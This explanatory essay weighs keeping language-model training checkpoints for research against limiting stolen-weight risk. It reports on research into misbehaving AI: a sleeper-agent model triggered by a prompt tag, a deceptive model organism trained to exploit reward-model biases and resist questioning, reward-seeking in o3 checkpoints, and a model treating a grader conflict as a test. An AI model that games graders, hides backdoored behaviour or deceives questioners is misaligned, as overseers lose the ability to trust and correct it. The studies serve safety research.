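# Keeping Training Checkpoints for Research While Limiting Copies of Model Weights

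## What checkpoints are and why research and security pull in opposite directions

A large language model computes its answers with billions of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights through a very long series of small adjustments over weeks or months. A checkpoint, or snapshot, is a copy of the weights that the developer saves at one point during training. Engineers save checkpoints so that they can restart training after a crash. Researchers want them because a series of checkpoints shows how the model's behavior developed. But anyone who holds a checkpoint can run it without the limits that the developer puts on the public product, so the people who protect models from theft want as few copies as possible. The conflict is sharpest for frontier models, which are at or near the highest capability of their time.

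### Weights, and what else a checkpoint holds

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines weights as the mathematical parameters a model uses to process inputs and generate outputs. They start out random. The model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one, and each training step adjusts the weights slightly to improve these predictions.

Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TierCheck*, a paper on faster checkpointing, divide a step into three parts. In the forward pass the model processes a batch of data, and the software computes the loss, a number for how wrong the predictions were. The backward pass computes the gradient, which gives for every weight how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Then an optimizer changes the weights. A common optimizer, Adam, does not follow the latest gradient alone. For each weight it keeps a running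 average *m* of the gradient and another, *v*, of the gradient's square:

$$m_t=\beta_1 m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)g_t,\qquad v_t=\beta_2 v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)g_t^2,\qquad w_t=w_{t-1}-\eta\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon}$$

Here *w* is the weight, *g* is its gradient, *η* is the learning rate (which sets the size of the steps), *β*₁ and *β*₂ are constants a little below 1, and *ε* is a small number that prevents division by zero. (The formula leaves out a correction that matters only early in training.) The software needs *m*, *v* and *w* to take the next training step, but only *w* to run the model. The *m* and *v* values are called the optimizer state, and they are needed to resume training exactly where it stopped.

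They are also large. Han and colleagues count 2 bytes per parameter for the working weights in the usual mixed-precision set-up, and 14 for the full training state. The other 12 bytes hold a more precise master copy of the weights (4 bytes) and the two running averages (4 bytes each). A model with 32 billion parameters therefore has 64 gigabytes of working weights and 448 gigabytes of training state. A model with a trillion parameters has 2 terabytes and 14 terabytes.

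A checkpoint for exact recovery also needs some bookkeeping data. NVIDIA's *Checkpointing*, a documentation page for its training software, lists the step count, the number of training samples already used, the position in the learning-rate schedule and the state of the random-number generator. NVIDIA makes the optimizer state optional, and its software can begin a new fine-tuning run from the weights alone. A team that keeps only the working weights therefore cuts its storage to a seventh and loses very little that most research needs, but it gains no security, because the weights are what a thief wants.

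### The stages that checkpoints come from

Training goes through stages, each with its own data and often its own method. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage for a family of models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2).

Pretraining is by far the longest stage. For the Olmo 3 models, it used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly web text and academic papers. Mid-training then used 100 billion tokens, chosen to improve mathematics, code and question answering. A short extension then trained the models to handle long documents. The result is the base model, which continues text well but makes a poor assistant.

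Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training shows it pairs of answers and shifts it toward the better one; the Olmo team used direct preference optimization (DPO). In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own attempts, and training rewards those that score well, for instance when a program confirms that the answer to a math problem is right. Post-training takes far less time than pretraining. Of the about 56 days Ai2 spent on Olmo 3 Think 32B, base training took 47 and post-training 9, so a schedule that saves at even time intervals will put most of its checkpoints in pretraining, whether or not the interesting changes happen there.

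The order of the later stages varies between models. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of what post-training does to a model's internals, describes the order used for several open models. OLMo 2 7B went through SFT, then DPO, then RL. Apertus 1.5 8B had RL before DPO, and a final alignment stage after both. Olmo 3 7B has separate branches of post-training. One optimizes the model for explicit reasoning, another optimizes it for conversation, and a third applies RL directly to the base model without SFT. "The checkpoint before RL" has therefore had different training in each case, so anyone who keeps checkpoints needs to record which stages came before each one.

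### Most checkpoints exist for recovery, and most can go

Large training runs fail often. Han and colleagues report that Meta had 466 interruptions over 54 days of training Llama 3, or one every 2.8 hours, and that 419 of them were unexpected failures. *LayerCheck* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a report of failures as often as every 45 minutes in large-scale training. If a run has saved its state, a failure erases only the work since the last save instead of sending the run back to its beginning. Saving more often reduces that loss but slows the run down. In earlier work cited in *LayerCheck*, checkpointing took up to 12% of training time, and 43% in extreme cases.

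A checkpoint loses nearly all its value for recovery once a newer one is safely stored, so training software includes rules for deleting old checkpoints. The defaults differ widely. AMD's *Checkpoint management* describes defaults that save a checkpoint every 500 steps and keep only the ten most recent. In OLMo-core's *train.callbacks*, part of the documentation for Ai2's training software, the default is to keep a permanent checkpoint every 250 steps. If the user also asks for temporary checkpoints in between, the software deletes them each time it saves a new checkpoint.

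OLMo 2 7B's pretraining ran for 928,646 steps, according to the checkpoint results in *How2Everything* (2026), a paper about a benchmark of how-to instructions. Keeping a permanent checkpoint every 250 steps would leave about 3,700 copies of the model, or some 52 terabytes of working weights. The rule of ten would leave ten copies, all from the last half a percent or so of the run. Neither number reflects a judgement about research, since 3,700 copies are far more than most studies could use and keeping only the last ten discards nearly the whole history.

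Three groups of researchers would benefit from a better choice of which checkpoints to keep. *Interpretability* researchers explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations, and often need only the checkpoints from just before and just after a change. The paper *Represented but misread* used the OLMo and Apertus models partly because their developers had released a checkpoint after each stage of post-training.

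Research on *training dynamics* is the study of how a model's abilities and inner workings change during training. Comparing the model only before and after training is rarely enough for this. Sun and colleagues tracked the layers of Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, through training and found that different layers did much of their changing at different times, which the first and last checkpoints alone would not have shown.

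*Evaluation* research measures what a model can do, and repeating the measurement across checkpoints shows when an ability appeared. On the how-to benchmark, OLMo 2 7B scored 0.09 at step 9,000 and 10.43 at the end of pretraining. Mid-training, a small fraction of the whole training process, raised the score to 22.29, and post-training raised it to 27.36. The 1B version rose from 1.59 to 6.39 in mid-training, then slipped to 5.96 in post-training, a drop small enough to be noise. Someone with only the two finished models could not have found out that so much of the improvement came during mid-training.

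### Why the guards of a model want few copies

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, is the standard treatment of the security side. It starts from the point that training a frontier model costs far more than running a stolen one. Training takes enormous quantities of data, hardware and expertise; RAND gives a reported cost of $78 million for GPT-4. Running a stolen model takes the weights, knowledge of the architecture, and computing power, which RAND estimated at the time to cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief also escapes the developer's monitoring. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time.

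Defenders can count, lock up and watch copies of a model's weights because the weights are files stored in specific places. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with the know-how behind a model, which sits in code, documents and people's heads and can escape in a short conversation. Each retained checkpoint adds another set of weights to watch.

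RAND grades a system's protection by the kind of attacker it could probably stop. The right-hand column gives one example measure per level, and each level also includes all the measures from lower levels.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop | One measure for weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted "spray and pray" attacks | Access control, with a log of who had access |
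| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights on servers only, never on local devices |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as a disgruntled employee | Use of the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, except for production use |

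The measures that RAND calls urgent for every frontier developer include centralizing all copies of the weights on a limited number of access-controlled, monitored systems and reducing the number of people who may access them. An archive of several hundred checkpoints on a shared research drive, open to anyone with a project, would violate both. Lisa Thiergart, a security specialist, said in an undated talk, *Security*, that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own laptops.

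RAND based the levels on expert judgement, not measurement, drawing on the literature and interviews with 32 specialists, 14 of whom worked at frontier AI companies. The specialists largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The scale works well as a common vocabulary, but it should not be used to estimate the probability of theft.

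RAND considered SL5 out of reach in 2024. A group with members from the AI companies, the security industry and government is trying to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), puts the most sensitive weights into "Weight Enclaves", isolated systems within a network that has no outside connection. It names interpretability, along with training and fine-tuning, as work that needs direct access to the weights and so belongs inside the enclaves, under their security rules. One of those rules is that no code may run until it has passed testing and carries a cryptographic signature. A researcher who rewrites an analysis script after every result would have to get new code tested and signed many times a day.

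### The order of the decision

This conflict does not apply to models whose checkpoints are public. Anyone can download the final weights of an open-weight model. A fully open model, such as Olmo 3 or Apertus, also comes with its training data, code and intermediate checkpoints (those from before the end of training). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that no one can recall such a release, and RAND concludes that guarding particular copies of a public model has no value. Research on these public checkpoints therefore does not add to the risk of theft.

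That suggests an order for decisions about a frontier model's checkpoints. A team might want to know whether its model learned to flatter users during supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or a later stage.

The first consideration is which checkpoints the team needs to answer its question. Here it needs only the base model and one checkpoint from the end of each post-training stage, perhaps four files. If the team had asked how the habit grew *during* RL, it would need a series of checkpoints from within that stage, but still none from early pretraining.

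Stored checkpoints can be stolen, and some are more attractive to a thief than others. A checkpoint from the end of RL may be almost as useful as the final product, while OLMo 2 7B at step 9,000 could do almost nothing on the how-to benchmark.

The team should then ask whether an open model will do. If the same habit appears in a public suite such as OLMo (or the older Pythia, for questions about pretraining), the team can do much of the work there. This depends on the result carrying over to a larger and differently trained model, and there is a serious risk that it won't.

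If the team does need its own model, it can try to store less. Dropping the optimizer state saves disk space, but to also reduce what could be stolen, the team would have to keep fewer runnable copies or keep measurements in place of the weights.

The last issue is access, meaning who may use the remaining checkpoints and through what software. RAND's idea of permitted interfaces matters here because such interfaces let people use a checkpoint without possessing it or being able to copy its weights freely.

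The early questions in this order can make the later ones smaller or unnecessary. They also have a deadline, because under a rule that retains the ten most recent checkpoints, the software may delete the files the team wants days after writing them, while the flattery may become apparent only after release. Recovering a lost checkpoint would mean repeating that part of the training, so the team has to choose what to keep before the run starts, when nobody yet knows all the questions.

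## Working out how many checkpoints a research question needs

Before a run starts, a team can say what kinds of question it expects to ask, even if it cannot list them all. Each kind needs a fairly predictable set of checkpoints, and the table gives typical requirements. "Data order" means a record of which training examples the model saw at which step.

| Question | Checkpoints | Where in training | Optimizer state | Data order |
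|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did this piece of training change inside the model? | 2 | Just before and just after | No | No |
| Which stage produced a behaviour? | One per stage, plus the starting point | End of each stage | No | No |
| When did a skill or internal mechanism appear? | About 10 to 150 | The whole run, closest together early on | No | Rarely |
| How would the model have responded to further training at each point? | A dozen or more | Both sides of a suspected change | No | No |
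| Which training examples produced a behaviour? | 1 to about 10 per run | Where the loss falls fastest | Only to follow the optimizer's exact steps | Only to find when the model saw an example |
| What would different data have done? | 1 | Just before the data changes | Yes | Yes |

### Two checkpoints to find what changed

Model diffing compares the internals of two checkpoints to find what the training between them changed. Weights are hard to read, so researchers usually compare activations, the intermediate values a model computes while processing an input. Activations are hard to read too, because a model packs many concepts into a limited number of dimensions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) helps by learning a large dictionary of features. Each feature is a direction in the space of activations, and a sum of a few features approximately reproduces the activations for any piece of text.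 A feature may match something a person can name, such as legal language or an apology.

A crosscoder learns one dictionary for two models at once. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) sets out the standard version. Researchers run the same text through a base model and its fine-tuned version. The crosscoder turns both sets of activations into a single short list of active features, then rebuilds each model's activations from that list. For the rebuilding it has a separate vector for each feature in each model, *d*(base) and *d*(ft), and the lengths of these two vectors show which model uses the feature:

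$$R_i=\frac{\lVert d_i^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\lVert d_i^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d_i^{\text{ft}}\rVert}$$

If *R* is near 0.5, both models use feature *i* about equally. If *R* is near 1, only the base model uses the feature, and if *R* is near 0, fine-tuning seems to have introduced it. The method needs two sets of weights and some text to run through them. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) shows that the two models can have different architectures.

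*R* can mislead, though. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) distinguishes features that only look new in the chat model from those that are new. A common training objective penalizes the crosscoder for the length of its vectors, so training may shrink a feature's base vector to almost nothing when the base model expresses the same concept through a combination of other features. The old concept then looks new. Crosscoders also favour what the two models share, so they can miss the small changes that narrow fine-tuning makes. *Delta-Crosscoder* is a variant built for that case. Extra checkpoints would not fix either problem, so neither problem justifies storing more than two.

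In 2024, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues on Anthropic's interpretability team took a different approach in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*. They started with an SAE dictionary trained on the original model and ordinary data, then continued training it along two routes. One route introduced the fine-tuning data first and then the fine-tuned model, and the other reversed the order. Each feature keeps its index throughout, so they could measure how far its vector rotated at each step. A feature that rotated strongly in the last step of both routes depended on the new data and the new model together, which made it a good candidate for something the model had learned in fine-tuning.

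Researchers tested stage-wise diffing on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to misbehave when a certain tag appears in the prompt. Of the 169 features that rotated most, an AI classifier linked 12% to the hidden behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. But in a control run that changed the data without including the sleeper agent, the classifier still linked 17% of the strongly rotated features to that behaviour. Most of those features fired on single words, and amplifying them did not produce the misbehaviour. The method is therefore good at finding relevant features but does not reliably exclude irrelevant ones. The crosscoders of the time also found the sleeper-agent features but could not separate them from many unrelated differences. Stage-wise diffing also requires the developer to keep the fine-tuning data as well as the two checkpoints.

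Diffing also works within pretraining. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) describes crosscoders for pairs and triplets of pretraining checkpoints, including Pythia models at 1 billion and 286 billion tokens. Between those two points, features for particular words faded, and detectors for broader grammatical categories emerged and strengthened. Two checkpoints that far apart can show that features changed, but not when. The crosscoders also fit widely separated checkpoints a little less well. Replacing the model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction mostly raised the loss by less than 0.2, but by about 0.35 for the widest gaps between checkpoints.

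### One checkpoint per stage

Comparing a base model with the finished assistant can reveal a new feature without showing which training stage introduced it. To identify the stage, researchers need the base model and a checkpoint from the end of each stage, as they do for the question about flattery.

Hoffend's *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism* studies a 70-billion-parameter model that researchers had trained to misbehave on purpose. The model first learned about the biases of reward models (models that score answers during training) from synthetic documents. Preference training then taught it to exploit those biases, and adversarial training taught it to resist questions about doing so. Hoffend had a checkpoint from each stage, stored as a small set of weights added to a shared base model. For four sparse autoencoder (SAE) features,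 Hoffend measured how much more strongly the feature activated in answers that concealed the behaviour than in answers that confessed it.

Two features associated with deflecting questions showed almost no difference after the first two stages, then rose to 0.040 and 0.012 after adversarial training. Another feature fell from 0.049 to 0.005, then rose to 0.017. A researcher without the middle checkpoint would have seen that feature fall to about a third of its earlier strength, but not that it had nearly disappeared in between.

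This illustrates the method well but is weak evidence about deception in general, because it covers one model and four features picked from 43, and shows only correlation. Any stage-by-stage comparison can also trace a habit to preference training without showing when during that stage the habit formed. It usually can't show whether the training method or the examples caused the habit either, because a stage usually changes both together.

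### The arithmetic of dating a change

Questions about *when* something happened require many more checkpoints. If a skill is absent in one saved checkpoint and present in the next, the researcher knows only that it appeared between them.

An error of 500 steps matters a great deal for something that happens at step 1,000 and hardly at all at step 100,000. It therefore makes sense to fix the *ratio* between neighbouring checkpoints instead of the number of steps. If the first save is at step *t*₀ and each later one is at *r* times the step of the one before, the saves fall at *t*₀, *rt*₀, *r*²*t*₀ and so on. To reach the last step, *T*, the team needs

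$$n = 1+\frac{\log(T/t_0)}{\log r}$$

checkpoints, rounded up. This dates any event between *t*₀ and *T* to within a factor of *r*.

For a run of 143,000 steps with the first save at step 1 and *r* = 2, the logarithms give 17.1, so the team needs 19 checkpoints. It needs 31 for *r* = 1.5 and 126 for *r* = 1.1, though the last number is slightly too high because no save can fall between steps 1 and 2. Training ten times as long adds far fewer checkpoints than lowering *r* from 2 to 1.1 does, only three or four at *r* = 2 and about 24 at *r* = 1.1. The 928,646 pretraining steps of OLMo 2 7B would need 21 checkpoints at *r* = 2 and 146 at *r* = 1.1, compared with roughly 3,700 if the team saved every 250 steps.

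If the team knows that nothing of interest happens before step 1,000 of the 143,000, it can also start saving checkpoints there, which reduces the number it needs from 19 to 9 at *r* = 2 and from 126 to 54 at *r* = 1.1.

The research group EleutherAI trained Pythia, a set of public language models built for studying training, for 143,000 steps. It saved every model at step 0, at the ten powers of two from 1 to 512, and then every 1,000 steps to the end, which makes 1 + 10 + 143 = 154 checkpoints (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, *Pythia*, 2023). Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so the later saves are about 2.1 billion tokens apart.

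The ratio between neighbouring saves in this schedule varies widely, from about 2 up to step 2,000, to 1.1 at step 10,000, to less than 1.01 at the end. Of the 154 checkpoints, 134 lie at or after step 10,000, where 29 would be enough to date an event to within a factor of 1.1. The extra ones are useful for studying brief changes late in training, such as a temporary dip in performance. For most dating questions, they add little, and the first 2,000 steps have too few checkpoints.

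Researchers who use Pythia tend to use only a sample of its checkpoints. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports on step 0, steps 1 to 512 and 1,000 to 128,000, doubling each time within both ranges, and step 143,000. Apart from step 0, this is almost exactly the *r* = 2 grid. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how models learn to handle ambiguous words, covers all 154 checkpoints of the smallest, 14-million-parameter model, but only 20 checkpoints of the larger ones. About 20 seems to be the usual number, at least where checkpoints are free to download and the limit is the compute needed to run them.

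Finding out when a skill appeared during training doesn't require optimizer state, and usually doesn't require the data order either. The data order is needed when research relates a skill to the data the model had been trained on by then. For example, Biderman and colleagues counted how often the terms in a question had occurred in the data up to each checkpoint, which they could do only because they knew the exact order of the data. In models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, accuracy began to correlate with those counts only after step 65,000, about 45% of the way through training.

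### Two studies with 20 and 10 checkpoints per model

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether different models learn skills in the same order. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a word or naming a country's capital, and 38 composite tasks that chain simple ones together, such as translating a word and then reversing its letters. They ran all 91 tasks on models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, using about 20 checkpoints per model from the first trillion tokens of training. They counted a skill as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed a fixed threshold.

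Tasks emerged in a similar order across models. The rank correlation between two models' orders (1 means identical, 0 means no relation) averaged 0.81 across 45 pairs of models and never fell below 0.64. In 54 of 76 cases, a composite task emerged no earlier than the tasks it was built from. For a composite task it had left out, the team could also predict much of the learning curve from how similar the model's internal representation of that task was to those of other tasks.

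The spacing of the checkpoints limits how much these numbers can show. Liu and colleagues give it as roughly 20 billion tokens, though 20 evenly spaced checkpoints over a trillion tokens would be 50 billion apart. Either way, with 91 tasks and only about 20 checkpoints at which each could be recorded as learned, there must be many ties. A tie between a composite task and its components counts as the expected order, and more closely spaced checkpoints could turn some of those ties into exceptions. Agreement between models also dropped substantially when the team defined "learned" as a fraction of each model's own best score. So 20 checkpoints seem enough to establish a broad order of skills, but not to determine which of two closely related skills was learned first.

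Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, used half as many checkpoints, 10 per model, spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. Xu screened every attention head in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B (a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token). An attention head is a component that determines how much information each token takes from each earlier token. If B followed A earlier in the text and A appears again, *induction heads* help the model predict B. Other heads become *attention sinks*, which put much of their attention on the first token, whatever it is.

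After 0.3% to 2% of training, the screen had already found two-thirds of the heads in the final induction circuit, the group of heads that together continue repeated patterns. Xu concludes that finding a circuit does not require the finished model. However, some strong early heads later lost the pattern and new ones took over, which is a reason not to keep only one early checkpoint. Of the heads that were in either the first or the final circuit, only about a third were in both. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads attended to the right token 165 and 156 times as strongly as to other tokens, but by the end of training these ratios had fallen to 3 and 1. The early checkpoint does not show which of its heads will last. Each final circuit has only three or four heads, so all these fractions rest on very few cases.

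### What a coarse grid misses

Xu's results also contain three good examples of what happens when checkpoints are too far apart.

In OLMo 1B, attention sinks made up 7% of all heads at 117 billion tokens and 70% at the next checkpoint in the study, at 264 billion. Xu calls this a sharp transition. The rise was faster than in the other two models, but the checkpoints are 147 billion tokens apart, so the two measurements are consistent with either a sudden jump or a steady climb between them.

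In Pythia 1B, induction heads and the first attention sinks both appeared between steps 512 and 3,000, so the study could not determine which came first. In the OLMo models, induction heads clearly appeared well before widespread attention sinks. Pythia has checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 2,000 that the study did not sample, so researchers could still examine that interval more closely. If a frontier model's developer had kept only checkpoints as widely spaced as the study's sample, researchers could not do this.

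OLMoE's earliest public checkpoint comes after 20 billion tokens, when the model already had at least five induction heads. These heads therefore formed within the first 20 billion tokens, and later checkpoints cannot narrow that range. A missing early checkpoint is worse than a missing middle one because it leaves the start of training as the only lower limit on when the event happened.

More checkpoints do not help if the definition of the event is unclear. Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, trained a small model on 100 million words and tracked how it handled 67 points of English grammar. They saved it often early on and less often later, partly because storing every step would have taken too much space. They used two statistical methods to date when the model began to tell correct sentences from incorrect ones. One detects the biggest shift in the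 average gap between the two kinds of sentence, and the other detects a change in the gap's whole distribution. For one type of question the methods gave steps 350 and 9,750, and for one type of verb, 30,000 and 8,200. These disagreements are far larger than any error from the *r* = 2 grid. Before moving to a finer grid, a team should confirm that its measure gives a stable date on the checkpoints it has.

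### Checkpoints as starting points for more training

Running a checkpoint doesn't show what it could do after a little more training. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Probe with Participation Trophies* by applying the same short course of reinforcement learning on simple arithmetic word problems to 37 checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, 25 from pretraining and 12 from mid-training. From each checkpoint they started four runs that rewarded correct answers and eight that rewarded answers by the equivalent of a coin toss, for a total of 444 runs of 500 steps each. The random rewards gave the model no information about which answers were right, so any improvement had to build on something already in the checkpoint or the prompts.

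Two checkpoints had the same accuracy of 3.5%, so an ordinary evaluation would not have distinguished them. With correct rewards, however, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%.

Across the series, Mao and colleagues found three phases. Early in pretraining, at 34 billion tokens, neither correct nor random rewards helped. By the end of pretraining, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 percentage points and random ones by only 4.3. At 5 billion tokens into mid-training, random rewards raised it by an average of 26.8 points.

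That last figure shows the danger of relying on one checkpoint per stage. Over the twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average gain from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and it exceeded 10 at only three of them. A researcher with a single mid-training checkpoint could have concluded that random rewards help a lot or that they hurt, depending on the checkpoint. Some of this variation is probably chance. At the checkpoint with the biggest gain, four of the eight runs reached between 59% and 77.5% and produced most of the average gain, so another eight runs could have given a quite different average. When results vary this much between runs, adding runs at each checkpoint may be more useful than adding checkpoints.

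The 12 mid-training checkpoints make up a third of the study's checkpoints but cover only 50 billion tokens, just over 1% of its training. Spacing the checkpoints evenly over the whole run would have put at most one in mid-training. The spacing formula therefore needs to restart at each change of stage, with *t*₀ counted from the beginning of the new stage.

These experiments need the weights but not the old optimizer state, because Mao and colleagues started a new optimizer for each run. They froze the original weights and trained a small set of additional ones. But the researcher still needs permission to train from the checkpoint, which is much broader than permission to send it prompts.

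### Tracing behaviour to training examples

Data attribution means finding which training examples made a model behave as it does. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, a method that makes the role of checkpoints explicit.

Suppose a researcher wants to know how a training step on example *z* affected another case *z′*, such as a flattering answer. In the simplest form of training, the step moves the weights against the gradient of the loss on *z*, scaled by the learning rate *η*. For a small step, the loss on *z′* drops by approximately *η* times the dot product of the loss gradients for *z* and *z′*, which is calculated by multiplying the gradients weight by weight and adding up the results. A positive dot product means the gradients point in similar directions, so the step made *z′* more likely, while a negative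 one means the step made it less likely.

An exact account would add this up over every step that used *z*, which would require the weights at each of those steps. Pruthi and colleagues therefore use only the saved checkpoints:

$$\text{influence}(z,z')=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\; g_i(z)\cdot g_i(z')$$

Here *k* is the number of checkpoints, *η*ᵢ is the learning rate around the time of checkpoint *i*, and *g*ᵢ(*z*) is the gradient of the loss on *z*, computed with the weights saved at that checkpoint. Suppose a toy model has two weights and two checkpoints, both with a learning rate of 0.1. If the two gradients at the first checkpoint are (2, −1) and (1, 1), their dot product is 1 and the contribution is 0.1. If the gradients at the second are (0.5, 0) and (−1, 3), their dot product is −0.5 and the contribution is −0.05. The total influence is 0.05, which is slightly helpful, but using only the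 last checkpoint would have given the opposite sign.

The derivation assumes that the model sees every example once between consecutive checkpoints, which fits small models that go through their data many times. In language-model pretraining, a model may see a document only once. The sum then measures the effect the document would have had if the model had seen it at each of the checkpoints. To estimate the document's actual effect, a researcher would want the checkpoint nearest to the step that used it, and finding that checkpoint requires the data order. The formula also assumes plain gradient descent. Following Adam's actual steps would require the running averages in the optimizer state. Pruthi and colleagues expect the simple form to remain useful anyway.

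In tests on small image models, Pruthi and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 10% of the training images and used TracIn to find them. With nine checkpoints, one every 30 passes through the data, more than 80% of the wrong labels appeared in the first fifth of the ranking, compared with less than half for two rival methods. An early checkpoint exposed more mislabelled deer and frogs, while a later one exposed more mislabelled trucks. In another test, a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step calculation better than the final checkpoint did. Checkpoints from periods when the loss was falling fast were more informative than the same number of evenly spaced ones, because gradients are small late in training.

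Recent papers differ in how many checkpoints they use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, says that using only selected checkpoints may make TracIn less accurate. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) uses only the final checkpoint, to save computing time. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) averages TracIn scores over many complete training runs, using 100 checkpoints for one language task (five from each of 20 runs) and 60 for another (six from each of ten runs). A frontier developer normally has only one run of its model, so it cannot average in this way.

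Storing more checkpoints probably would not solve the main problem with data attribution for language models. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents had taught it each one. TracIn found fewer than 35% of the right documents when tracing an invented function. Two methods that do not follow the training path did better, at least when few documents taught the same fact. The largest improvement came from replacing the usual loss with one that does not ignore words the model already predicts confidently, and scoring each document only by its most relevant words. These changes raised the share of right documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods. On this evidence, keeping a handful of well-chosen checkpoints for attribution seems reasonable, but keeping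 hundreds would be hard to justify. A team can also record gradients during training, as in *Traceprop* (2026), instead of recomputing them afterwards.

All these methods only estimate influence. Changing the data and training again tests it directly, and requires the fewest checkpoints but the most information about each. Biderman and colleagues took a Pythia checkpoint, restored its optimizer state, and repeated the last 7% of the run (21 billion tokens) on the same data in the same order, but with feminine pronouns in place of masculine ones. They did this for four model sizes, and also repeated the last 21% for one of them. On one of their two bias benchmarks, the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, went from favouring stereotyped answers to favouring the opposite. Because everything else stayed the same, they could attribute the change to the pronouns. If they had kept only the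 weights, they would have had to restart with an empty optimizer and use a different sequence of examples, either of which could have shifted the result.

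## What developers have learned from checkpoints of their own frontier models

Most of the experiments described so far used public models. Only the developers of frontier models have the equivalent checkpoints, and since 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI have published several studies comparing theirs. Most of these studies examine whether training taught a model to behave well only because it expects a test or a grader. This is hard to judge from the finished model alone, since it would pass its tests either way. The main results are based on only a few checkpoints, sometimes just two.

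### Reward-seeking in four checkpoints of o3

During reinforcement learning, a grader (a program or another model) scores each of the model's attempts. The model can earn high scores by learning to do what its developers want or by learning to do whatever the grader rewards. These lead to different behaviour only where the grader rewards something the developers did not intend.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research measured reward-seeking in four checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Reward-seeking here means acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. All four checkpoints came from a stretch of RL that trained only capabilities, before any safety training.

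Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is an unreliable way to test whether a model follows it, because a capable model may disbelieve the statement or recognize the test. When the team tried this kind of prompt on GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, the model treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code the user would prefer.

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on thousands of invented memos, news articles and papers that took a claim for granted. Here "belief" means only that the model acts as if a claim were true. One claim was that OpenAI's grader scores code with list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) higher than code with ordinary loops.

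A single false belief is not enough, because a model that starts writing list comprehensions may have concluded that users like them too. Early trials ran into exactly this problem. The solution was to set the grader against another party and train two copies of the same checkpoint. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. In the second copy's documents, the preferences are the other way round. Both copies then do the same coding tasks. In a shorter account of the work, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call the difference between the copies the grader gap:

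$$\text{grader gap}=R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

*R* is the share of answers that contain a feature *f*, such as list comprehensions, and ¬*f* is the opposite feature. *G* stands for the grader's supposed preference and *D* for the other party's. The gap is 1 if the model always follows the grader, −1 if it always follows the other party, and 0 if it ignores both. A rate already close to 0 or 1 can get only slightly closer to that limit, so the main comparison replaces each *R* with its log-odds, ln(*R*/(1 − *R*)).

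The team used three features of coding style and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership, and an invented EU law as a control. Four parties make six pairs, so each checkpoint needed 3 × 6 × 2 = 36 fine-tuned copies. The team tested every copy on 14 coding evaluations.

Averaged over the evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints against all three other parties. The gaps between pairs without the grader changed much less. The growth was clear and nearly steady on two of the four main evaluations. On the other two, the change was smaller, and for some pairs it was uncertain or slightly negative.

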